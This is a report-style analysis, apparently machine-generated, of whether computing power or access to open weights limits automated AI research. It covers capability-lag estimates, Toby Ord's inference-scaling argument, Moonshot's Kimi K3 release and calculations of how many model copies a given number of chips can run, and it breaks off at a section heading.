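# Computing power as a limit on automated AI research with open-weight models

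## Open-weight models and automated AI research: the background

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on their own or rented chips. The weights are numbers, trillions of them in the largest models, that determine how the model turns input text into output text. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 are closed models because both companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell the output.

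During 2026, the best open-weight models stayed within a few months of the best closed ones, while closed models took over a sizeable share of AI research work. If both trends continue, many companies, states and private groups will soon have a model that can do AI research. What they could achieve with it depends partly on how much computing power they have.

Open weights are a weaker standard than open source. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code, so that others can replicate them. Most of the strong downloadable models come with neither. Some also have licence conditions. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, asks companies that sell access to its Kimi K3 to make a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue. Courts have hardly tested such terms, and the terms don't prevent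 anyone from downloading the model.

### Weights, training and inference

Developers produce the weights through training, in which they feed the model enormous amounts of text and gradually adjust the numbers to improve its output. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the result is a file of weights. Running the finished model is called inference, and it also requires chips. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text somewhat shorter than an average English word, and the chips must do arithmetic with billions of weights for each token it writes.

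The largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware just to load. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which comes to 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs 18 of them to hold the model. Smaller models need less hardware but are less capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best model that fits on one graphics chip scores 23 points below the top of a widely used index of ability, and the best that fits on one server scores 10 points below. The 1,411 developers Mozilla surveyed named the cost of infrastructure and computing more often than any other difficulty with open models.

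Everyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the same file, but some can run more copies of it than others. A copy is one running instance of a model working on its own task, and many copies share the same chips. A fleet is all the copies that one actor runs at once. A small fleet has about 100 copies, a medium one 10,000 and a large one 1,000,000. A fleet's inference compute is the chips and running time it uses. Since chips differ in power, analysts compare stocks of them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip.

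### What it would mean to automate AI research

AI researchers choose an idea, write the code to try it, run experiments and read the results, then usually return to an earlier step. Much of this work aims at better algorithms and model designs. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has sometimes called such improvements "compute multipliers", because a better method has the same effect as more computing power in training. Cotra adds that finding them takes more than researchers' labour. Testing an idea about training requires training a model, which takes chips.

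Automated research uses computing power in two ways. Inference compute runs the AI researchers. Experiment compute is the chips and running time used to test their ideas, mainly by training and evaluating models. An actor can have enough compute for one of these uses and far too little for the other.

AI research can be automated to different degrees. An assistant writes code or looks for errors while a person decides what to do next. An agent, such as what OpenAI calls an automated research intern, takes over a longer stretch of the work, from a stated goal to a finished experiment. A research-capable model can do most of the work of AI research with little human help. We can compare its output with that of people in researcher-days, where one researcher-day is the work a skilled human researcher does in eight hours.

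Open-weight models already handle the middle of this range. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes an internal test in which the company's newest model built a simulator of human walking. Over 167 missions and 420 reviews, the model then analysed results, diagnosed faults and revised the program that controls the simulated figure's movements. The figure collapsed within seconds at first but eventually walked for 11.2 seconds. When changes to the reward signal failed to improve the arm motion, the model investigated the simulator's dynamics instead. This is recognisably experimental work, though Moonshot chose the example and presumably the goal.

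The best evidence on closed models comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had unusual access to Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

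Choosing what to work on remains the models' weak point. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but the merit of a research direction may take months to become clear. Calling any public model research-capable today would therefore be an overstatement, though the closed models are near enough that it makes sense to ask when open-weight models will follow.

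### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. It can be measured by finding the first day on which a closed model scored as high as the open model on a given scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with a score of 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had a lag of 177 days.

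The lag depends on how recently someone released a strong open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The other 29 days have passed since then, and the lag will keep growing until a better open model appears.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, makes the GLM series. In October, its GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models on an index of hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used that index to compare it with closed models. The table lists the four releases that determined how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in late 2026, with day counts from Raschka and the GLM-5.3 figure from Barry.

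| Model | Developer | Weights public | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2026 | 95 days at release |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | August 2026 | 6–7 months, hacking ability only |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 4 November 2026 | 64 days at release; 93 on 3 December |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 1 December 2026 | 175 days at release; 177 on 3 December |

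The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and estimates the difficulty of each so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months, or about 7 points. Its latest average, from May 2026, is four months or 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla used the same index to report a gap of 5 points on 1 September, after the release of Kimi K3. None of these gaps is large compared with the uncertainty in the scores. In May, Kimi K2.6, then a leading open model, scored 151.6 (interval 148.4 to 159.3), while GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 (interval 155.4 to 165.8).

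Task length offers another yardstick. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found closed models ahead by a factor of 1.74 in task length. With closed horizons doubling every 5.5 months in that fit, the factor converts into time as follows:

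lag = 5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla calls its method a simplified reproduction, and the lag it estimates depends heavily on the doubling time. Newsroom America reported that the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months in METR's original plot. If the factor of 1.74 still held, the lag at that pace would be 3.2 months, by this report's calculation. It is hard to tell whether the factor still holds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR measures only some releases, and METR seems to have published no horizon for Kimi K3 or any newer open-weight model.

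The broad indices and the task-length fit both give a lag of about three to four months, but there are good reasons to think the true lag is longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months where the test data are public and 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can tune a model to a test, deliberately or not, when its questions are public.

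In Amazon (2026), the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a commonly used coding benchmark, while Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. But on coding tasks from Amazon's own business, which the company keeps out of training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 and Kimi scored 58.6. Amazon was promoting its own open model, Ergo, which beat Kimi on those private tasks, so the comparison between the open models deserves some suspicion. The company had less reason to exaggerate the lead of closed models over Ergo, which trailed Opus 5.5 by 20 points.

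A large gap in score can still be a short gap in time, because the frontier is moving so quickly that models released half a year apart differ greatly in ability. On the same private tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, a little over six months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work at the command line, Kimi scored 35.7, far below the 67.9 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but far above the 6.3 of GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that top scores on its index had lately been rising almost twice as fast as in the two years before, so a four-month lag now spans a larger difference in ability than it once did.

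All these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy, so they leave out a part of the lag that nobody outside the companies can measure. As Raschka points out, the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, and they would use those private models for their research. For AI research, four months is therefore better read as the low end, and six months or more behind the best private models seems a safer working figure.

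### Near-ties

A near-tie occurs when several actors have models of almost equal ability at the same time. Something close to this happened in October, when Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The near-tie lasted a matter of weeks. By 4 December, new closed models had come out and Kimi trailed the best of them by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

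A short lag has a different effect in AI than in most technologies, because published weights can be copied. Once one developer releases a model's weights, anyone with an internet connection can have the same model within days, even with no talent for building models. By contrast, a country that is six months behind in jet engines still has to build them, and its neighbours gain nothing when it succeeds. Suppose a closed laboratory gets a research-capable model next year and open-weight models remain around half a year behind. A single company in Hangzhou or Seattle could then release an equivalent around six months later, giving thousands of organisations the same automated AI researcher, not far behind the leader's.

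That reasoning assumes that possessing the model is what matters. An actor with 18 chips and an actor with a million would hold the same weights, but only the second could run a large number of AI researchers and supply the computing power for their experiments. This raises the question of whether the number of actors who matter is the number who hold the weights or the number who can run them at scale.

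## The argument that chips matter more than weights

People discussing open-weight models often confuse possession, access and capacity. Possession means having the file of weights. Access means being able to use the model through a service that someone else runs. Capacity means having enough chips, owned or rented, to run many copies.

An actor can have possession of a model, access to one, or the capacity to run one without having the other two. A student who downloads Kimi K3 possesses it but lacks the chips to run it. A company that buys tokens from Moonshot has access only while Moonshot has spare chips and is willing to sell. A cloud company with idle chips has capacity, but nothing worth running on them until somebody publishes a good model.

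Publishing a model's weights lets anyone have a copy. It also widens access, because any company with suitable hardware can then sell use of the model, but it does not increase the world's supply of chips.

Early in 2026, when demand for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model outgrew the supply, some business clients offered tens of millions of dollars in spending commitments and prepaid guarantees to get priority on Moonshot's chips, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). K2.5 was an open-weight model, so these clients could have downloaded it for free, but they wanted chips to run it on.

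### The five premises

Applied to automated AI research, the argument that chips matter more than weights has five premises.

1. Research progress depends on how much work a model's copies do. Two actors with the same weights will progress at different speeds if one gets a hundred times as many researcher-days out of them.
2. A useful amount of work needs many copies at once. A single copy might do the same work eventually, but its results would come too late to matter.
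3. Many copies need more chips than most holders of the weights have.
4. Holders without the chips cannot obtain them in time, which at the current pace means within months, before the leaders have moved on to a better model.
5. Research also needs chips for experiments.

The conclusion is that a near-tie in models leaves only a few effective competitors, meaning actors whose research can keep pace with the leaders'.

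The argument combines two claims about small holders. They lack the inference compute to run enough AI researchers, and they lack the experiment compute to test enough ideas, however many researchers they run. Showing that 100 copies are enough would answer the first claim but not the second. Both claims assume that money cannot quickly buy a large block of chips, so the fourth premise is the most important.

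The conclusion also applies only to competition. A group that wants one particular result, such as a way into one company's network, does not need to keep pace with OpenAI.

### Ord's argument about inference

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gives the closest published version of the argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). He begins by noting that for years developers improved their models mostly by scaling up pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In 2024 OpenAI showed with its o1 model that performance also rises when a model does more inference, the computation it uses to answer each question. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference on a task can give the same benefit as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, though the gains often level off after a few further factors of ten.

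Ord then supposes that most further growth in computing power goes into running finished models for users (inference at deployment), while the models themselves stay at about the level of GPT-5.

The number of copies falls first. Once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that they could run "millions" of copies. Ord treats this number as important because it determines how much changes on the day the model is ready. With a fixed stock of chips, the arithmetic is simple:

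copies = total inference the chips can do ÷ inference each copy uses

If each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can run 1% as many copies. The table gives this report's calculations for the three fleet sizes.

| Copies the chips could run before | Copies after a 100-fold rise in inference per task |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (large fleet) | 10,000 |
| 10,000 (medium fleet) | 100 |
| 100 (small fleet) | 1 |

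Ord notes that the developer could instead keep all the copies and let each run 100 times more slowly. Amodei estimated that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so the slowed copies would work at between a tenth of human speed and full human speed. The output in researcher-days is the same either way.

The large fleet in the table has 10,000 times as many copies as the small one both before and after the increase in inference per task, so the increase doesn't widen the relative gap between rich and poor holders. It hurts poor holders more only if a fleet below some minimum size achieves very little, which Ord doesn't try to show. The analysis is good support for the premise that many copies need a lot of chips, but it gives no independent reason to think that useful research needs many copies.

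Ord's second consequence is that the first human-level systems become more expensive to run. If they had come from pre-training alone, they might have cost much less than human labour, and their owners could have spent the profits on more chips and more copies. But each tenfold increase in inference can raise the running cost by up to ten times. In an invented example, a 100-fold increase raises the cost of an AI researcher-day from $20 to $2,000, which is more than most employers pay a person for a day. Ord expects there may be a period when human-level systems cost more than people. Policymakers could then see demonstrations, and safety researchers could study the systems, before the systems transformed the economy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord recalled a small-scale precedent, in which the preview version of OpenAI's o3 model cost more to run on a puzzle than people, who would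 solve it for under $5. That model could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads them legally, avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. If inference is most of the total cost, having the weights saves little. Ord concludes that open-weight models would then become less valuable to users and less worrying as a way for dangerous abilities to spread. In the February version of the abstract of Ord (2025), *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the effect of inference scaling was to "lower the importance" of open-weight models. By October, the wording was the more cautious "somewhat lower".

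Ord makes an exception for actors who need only a few tasks done, such as someone seeking the information needed to acquire chemical or biological weapons. Such a person doesn't need to run many copies of a model and can use 1,000 or even 100,000 times the usual amount of inference on a handful of questions. In one of Ord's illustrations, a model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷. For this kind of user, inference scaling makes weak open models more useful, at least until the gains level off. It is unclear whether AI research fits this exception. Running thousands of routine experiments seems to require many copies, while finding the one idea that makes those experiments worth running may be closer to the tasks Ord describes.

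#### When the inference goes into training

All of this changes if developers use the extra inference during training. They might have a model think for a long time to produce high-quality text, then train the next model on it. They might also use what Ord calls iterated distillation and amplification, in which they boost a model with extra inference, train a new model to give the boosted answers without it, then repeat the cycle with the new model.

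Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. It searched through possible moves to improve on its neural network's first choices, then trained the network to make better choices without the search. After 40 days it reached an Elo rating (the standard scale of playing strength) of 5,185, when the best humans were in the low 3,000s. With the search switched off, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a professional.

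If the method worked as well for language models, much of the benefit of that inference would end up in the weights. Anyone who downloaded them would get that benefit without running the inference again, and open weights would regain their importance. AlphaGo Zero only partly supports this, since it lost 2,130 Elo points without its search. Ord doubted in 2025 that the method would carry over, because no laboratory had visibly made it work for language models. He also warned that companies could use it to make their private models much stronger without outsiders knowing, which would make the capability lag even harder to measure.

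Ord expected developers to use inference in both ways, and the open-weight models of 2026 do not fit the pure deployment scenario, because developers have kept building larger models as well as letting them think for longer. DeepInfra's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes K3 as the first publicly available model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. In July, K3 wrote 130 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index, about twice the median for comparable models. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, while the median for open-weight models in November was $1.84. Using a larger model takes more computation per token, and using more tokens per task adds to the total. Both reduce how many copies a given stock of chips can run.

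### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Kimi K3 is a test of the distinction between having a model and being able to run it, because only Moonshot had the weights for about eleven days, and it did not have enough chips.

Moonshot opened the model to customers in mid-July. On 19 July, the company said that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its expectations and were close to the limits of its computing clusters (Cheng, *Moonshot AI’s IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3*). It stopped taking new consumer subscriptions and kept its chips for existing subscribers. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) linked the pause to China's difficulty in getting AI chips, which the United States has restricted since 2022. Moonshot had raised about $3 billion between January and May, so lack of money was not the obvious cause. Cheng suggests that the company's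 earlier spending on computing had not kept up with the jump in demand.

Throughout the pause, Moonshot kept to its plan to publish the weights by 27 July. In Krywko (2026), *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains why a company short of chips might do this: "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot released the weights on the 27th, along with some of its software for running the model efficiently and running agents at scale. The same day, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to competing hosts. Most charged the same price as Moonshot.

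By the second half of August, Moonshot was accepting new subscribers again. K3 had entered OpenRouter's ten most used models after its launch and then dropped out. Cheng thinks this may be because cost and scarce capacity still limited its use. By November, OpenRouter listed more than 15 hosts for K3. DeepInfra, which also sells access to the model, reproduces speed tests by Artificial Analysis in which Nebius, a cloud company, produced 227.6 tokens a second, Amazon's Bedrock service 165.4 and Moonshot 46.6. The tests measure the speed of a single request, and a host can choose to serve more customers more slowly, so Nebius didn't necessarily have five times Moonshot's capacity. But the tests do show that other companies could run K3 at least as well as Moonshot.

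The release fits the third premise well because it relieved the shortage through companies that already had data centres. Analysts told Reuters that few customers were likely to run K3 on their own hardware because of the computing costs. Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reports that Moonshot was asking the three companies for up to 30% of their revenue from the model. Anyone could download K3, but the number of hosts selling it on OpenRouter was only in the teens.

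Moonshot's chip shortage is weaker evidence about research. The company ran short while serving paying customers, and a company in that position can still reserve chips for its own AI researchers by turning customers away, as Moonshot more or less did with new subscribers.

### The case that weights matter more

Someone who thinks the weights are the hard part can point to the same events. Before 27 July, Nebius could not have run K3 however much it spent on chips. A day later, it needed only the kind of hardware that many companies own. Making such a model requires a skilled team as well as training chips, while running it requires equipment that is already on the market. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model page lists a compatible Dell server. An actor with a tenth of the leader's chips can also do roughly a tenth of the leader's work, but an actor without a model can do none. On this view, the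 release of the weights is the large step, and differences in hardware only determine how fast each holder progresses afterwards.

The actor doesn't need to own the chips, either. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, a copy of a guide from Amazon's cloud business, sets out two ways to run the model on rented machines. Ord's own analysis is that inference doesn't need one enormous data centre, because copies can work in many places at once. He infers that smaller companies may find it easier to compete and that export controls and data-centre monitoring will be less effective. If so, the shift to inference that makes each copy more expensive also makes chips easier to find, which is a serious problem for the fourth premise for small fleets. The K3 case is little help in judging a fleet of a million, because it involved customers buying ordinary amounts of computing. A newcomer would need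 far more chips for a million copies, and might want them in the same month as everyone else who had just downloaded the model.

The remaining objection is that a few good copies may be enough. Research results vary so much in value that one better training method can be worth more than a thousand routine experiments. A holder can also concentrate its computing on a few hard problems. By this report's calculation, chips that run 10,000 ordinary copies could instead give each of ten problems 1,000 times the usual inference. And once anyone has found a good method, every other copy can use it without repeating the research, so a small fleet that finds it first is at little disadvantage.

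If this is right, the second premise fails and the conclusion has to rest on premise 5, about experiments. Both sides can cite AlphaGo Zero. Ord describes it as the work of a small team, which suggests that a handful of good researchers can be enough. But the team worked at a leading laboratory, and its program played 29 million games against itself before it stopped improving.

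## How many copies a given number of chips can run

The third premise was that running many copies takes more chips than most holders of the weights have. Whether this is true depends on how many copies each chip can run, which varies widely. One recent chip can run about 50 copies of one model, while a single copy of a larger model working with long texts may need more than one chip.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

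A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt, which for an AI researcher might contain instructions, some code and the results of earlier experiments. It processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and computes a set of numbers for each one, which it will use when processing later tokens. The chips store these numbers in the KV cache (KV stands for "keys and values"), so the model doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for each token it writes. In the second stage, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

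A chip's arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it moves data from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, limit how fast it can do this work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates both limits for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 connected Nvidia Blackwell chips. K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its weights are split into "experts" and each token passes through only a few of them. As a result, the model uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so it needs about 0.9 milliseconds to read all the weights once.

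Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, because one reading of the weights serves every token in the prompt. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond for a prompt of 8,000 tokens and about 100 milliseconds for 100 such prompts, while reading the weights takes 0.9 milliseconds in both cases.

During decode, the rack rereads the weights for every token. Writing 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 reads, or 868 milliseconds, plus about half a millisecond per copy to read its KV cache. The arithmetic for those tokens takes 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds per copy, based on Epoch AI's figures. Memory bandwidth therefore limits decode speed, and when few copies are running, the arithmetic circuits are idle nearly all the time.

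### Why many copies are cheaper together

The 868 milliseconds stay the same for one copy or several hundred, because one reading of the weights can produce a token for every copy. The copies that share a reading form a batch. Each copy still has its own prompt to process and its own KV cache to read, so that work grows with the size of the batch.

Operators can also use the idle arithmetic circuits to start on the next prompts while the chips are still writing earlier answers, a technique known as chunked prefill. Epoch AI assumes that the two kinds of work overlap, so the slower one determines how long everything takes. If *B* is the number of copies in the batch, and each has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000, then:

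time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × *B* (arithmetic) and 869 + 0.5 × *B* (moving data)

tokens written per second = 1,000 × *B* ÷ time in seconds

With 100 copies, moving the data takes 919 milliseconds and the rack writes about 109,000 tokens a second, by this report's calculation from the formula. With 869 copies, the arithmetic takes as long as moving the data, and the rack writes 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond that, the time spent on arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of copies, so adding more slows every copy and leaves total output unchanged. Longer prompts need more arithmetic, so at 25,000 tokens this limit is reached with only 130 copies.

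The efficiency gains from scale run out early, which matters when comparing small and large holders of chips. Adding chips increases arithmetic and bandwidth together, so in this simple model the threshold is about 870 copies on either eight or 72 chips. By this report's calculation, a fleet of 100 copies on eight chips would get only about a sixth of the possible output from each chip. A fleet of 10,000 gets nearly all the gains from batching, and a fleet of a million gets no more, though it may gain a little from better hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports that GB300 racks, the successor to the GB200, produce 32% more output per chip than B300 chips.

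Tests on the larger Kimi K3 show that running a single copy wastes much of the chips' capacity. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, reports that one user on 16 GB300 chips got 118 tokens a second, or about 7 per chip. LMSYS (2026), which also develops serving software, reached about 113 tokens a second in total with a single request and 2,633 tokens a second per chip when serving at scale, although the 2,633 may include tokens read as well as written.

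Speculative decoding reduces the waste. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. This raised the speed for vLLM's single user from 118 tokens a second to 370. The gain is smaller on a busy system. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding triples decode speed but raises total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up prefill.

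### The smallest system that can hold the model

A trillion-parameter model such as K2.6 needs seven H100s just to hold its weights. The usual unit is a server with eight chips. Baseten's *Kimi K2 Thinking at 140+ TPS on NVIDIA Blackwell* describes fitting an earlier Kimi model of the same size onto eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, with plenty of memory left for the KV cache.

Kimi K3 needs more chips. AMD (2026) measured its weights at 1.56 terabytes, above the 1.4 terabytes expected at half a byte per parameter, because Moonshot stores some of them at higher precision. Holding the weights therefore takes 20 H100s rather than 18. vLLM recommends eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips, and gives 16 as the minimum for the older B200. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour. Moonshot has not published a minimum, according to Northflank, but recommends clusters of at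 least 64 chips.

A server that can load K3 can't necessarily run many copies of it at once. On each chip in AMD's eight-chip set-up, the weights occupy 191 of the 288 gibibytes of memory, and a single context of a million tokens takes another 14. By this report's calculation, the remaining memory would hold about 50 contexts of 128,000 tokens, and fewer after allowing for the memory the software uses. A hundred copies with contexts that long would need at least two such servers, or would have to store part of their KV cache elsewhere.

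### From racks to fleets

Real chips fall well short of their specifications. To correct for this, Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, a public collection of inference tests by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. The formulas fit best when they assumed that chips achieve 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, and that each token takes an extra 5 milliseconds. These corrections reduced the estimate for a GB200 rack with speculative decoding from about 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens a second.

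Epoch AI then applied the model to all the GB200 and GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 48,000 racks with 3.4 million chips. Together, the racks could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

Dividing by the number of racks, and then by the speed of one copy, gives the number of copies per rack. The calculation here uses 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI treats as the slowest speed that users find acceptable. With short prompts:

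20 billion ÷ 48,000 racks ÷ 35 tokens per second ≈ 12,000 copies per rack

The KV caches for 12,000 copies would fit in a GB200 rack, since at 0.28 gigabytes each they need 3.4 of its 13.4 terabytes of memory. The table gives this report's calculations for all three prompt lengths and fleet sizes. The minimum in every case is eight chips, or one ordinary server.

| Prompt length | Copies per rack | Chips for 100 copies | Chips for 10,000 copies | Chips for 1,000,000 copies |
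|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 12,000 | 8 | 60 | 6,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 3,600 | 8 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 300 | 24 | 2,400 | 240,000 |

The first row matters least because agents rarely work with so little text. Epoch AI cites evidence that a coding agent's request averages about 25,000 tokens and notes that long sessions can reach several hundred thousand. In the other rows, a medium fleet needs about 200 to 2,400 chips and a large one needs 20,000 to 240,000. The highest figure, 240,000, is about 7% of the 3.4 million chips in Epoch AI's count.

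The first row is also too optimistic. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* reports 8,980 tokens a second per GB200 chip with prompts of 8,000 tokens, at 64 tokens a second for each user. SemiAnalysis prices its results by total tokens, so this figure presumably includes prompt tokens. Only one token in nine would then be output, or about 72,000 output tokens a second per rack, against Epoch AI's 400,000. Running each copy more slowly would close some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Epoch AI warns that the largest tests behind its calibration used far fewer chips than a full rack.

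### Stored context and idle time

Epoch AI treats each request as new, so in the long-context case the rack has to read 128 tokens for every token it writes. But an agent's successive requests overlap heavily. The agent writes a short command, a tool such as a compiler runs it, and the model then receives everything it had before plus the tool's output. If the chips still have the KV cache from the previous request, they only have to process the new part.

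*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark built at SemiAnalysis from 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. When the team replayed 384 sessions at once on eight B300 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large open-weight model, the chips already had 91% of the input in memory.

If a rack had already stored the whole of each 128,000-token prompt, it could run roughly 1,000 copies of K2.6, compared with 300 in the table. The cache takes up about 4.5 gigabytes per copy, and the chips have to read all of it for each new token. At 35 tokens a second, that is 157 gigabytes a second for each copy. At Epoch AI's 30% efficiency, a rack moves 173 terabytes a second. Reading the weights uses about 17 of them, leaving about 156 for reading the caches. By this report's calculation, a million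 copies would then need about 72,000 chips instead of 240,000, before any gain from speculative decoding.

The saving depends on storing the cache. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, explain that when the chips' memory is full, the cache spills into the server's main memory and then onto disks. Fetching it back is slow but still worthwhile. In one test that Quilici and colleagues cite, loading 32,000 tokens of stored context from main memory took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds.

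Running many copies also takes good software. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* compared a plain set-up on 24 GB200 chips with one that used speculative decoding, moved stored context to other memory and sent each request to the chips that already had its context. The second produced roughly three times as much output per chip. A group that downloads a model and runs it with default settings could therefore need three times the hardware of an expert operator. But much of the best software is free, so this disadvantage is easier to fix than a shortage of chips.

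Copies also spend time waiting for their tools, and the chips can serve other copies during that time. In the SemiAnalysis recordings, the median wait was 3.84 seconds. At 35 tokens a second, a copy needs about 13 seconds to write 444 tokens, so it would be idle for a little under a quarter of the time. The same chips could therefore run about 1.3 times as many copies. Copies doing AI research may wait far longer than coding agents, since training even a small model can take hours. Thousands of waiting copies need very little inference compute, but their experiments also need chips.

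### A direct measurement

The most relevant benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, directly measures how many agents a system can run at once. Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens, and adds agents until the system can no longer maintain a set speed (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). The test allows reuse of stored context and simulates waits for tools.

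NVIDIA reports that a GB300 chip ran 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents at 30 tokens a second, or about 4,100 per rack. The table's figure for prompts of similar length, 3,600, is close. This is partly luck, because DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, compared with K2.6's 32 billion, which should reduce the number of copies, while the reuse of context should increase it. The agreement is still the best reason to trust the middle row.

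Each H200, a chip from Nvidia's previous generation, ran only 1.4 agents. By this report's calculation, 10,000 copies would need about 170 GB300s or 7,100 H200s, and a million would need about 17,000 GB300s or 710,000 H200s. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system for the test, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s itself, so better tuning might reduce the 41-fold difference. Even so, the number of copies a chip can run depends heavily on its type. Baseten notes that export restrictions keep Blackwell chips out of China, where companies such as Moonshot design their models for the older generation. The next generation may widen the gap again. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims that its new Vera Rubin racks can do up to 30 times as much inference per megawatt as the GB300, but SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result.

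### Larger models and faster copies

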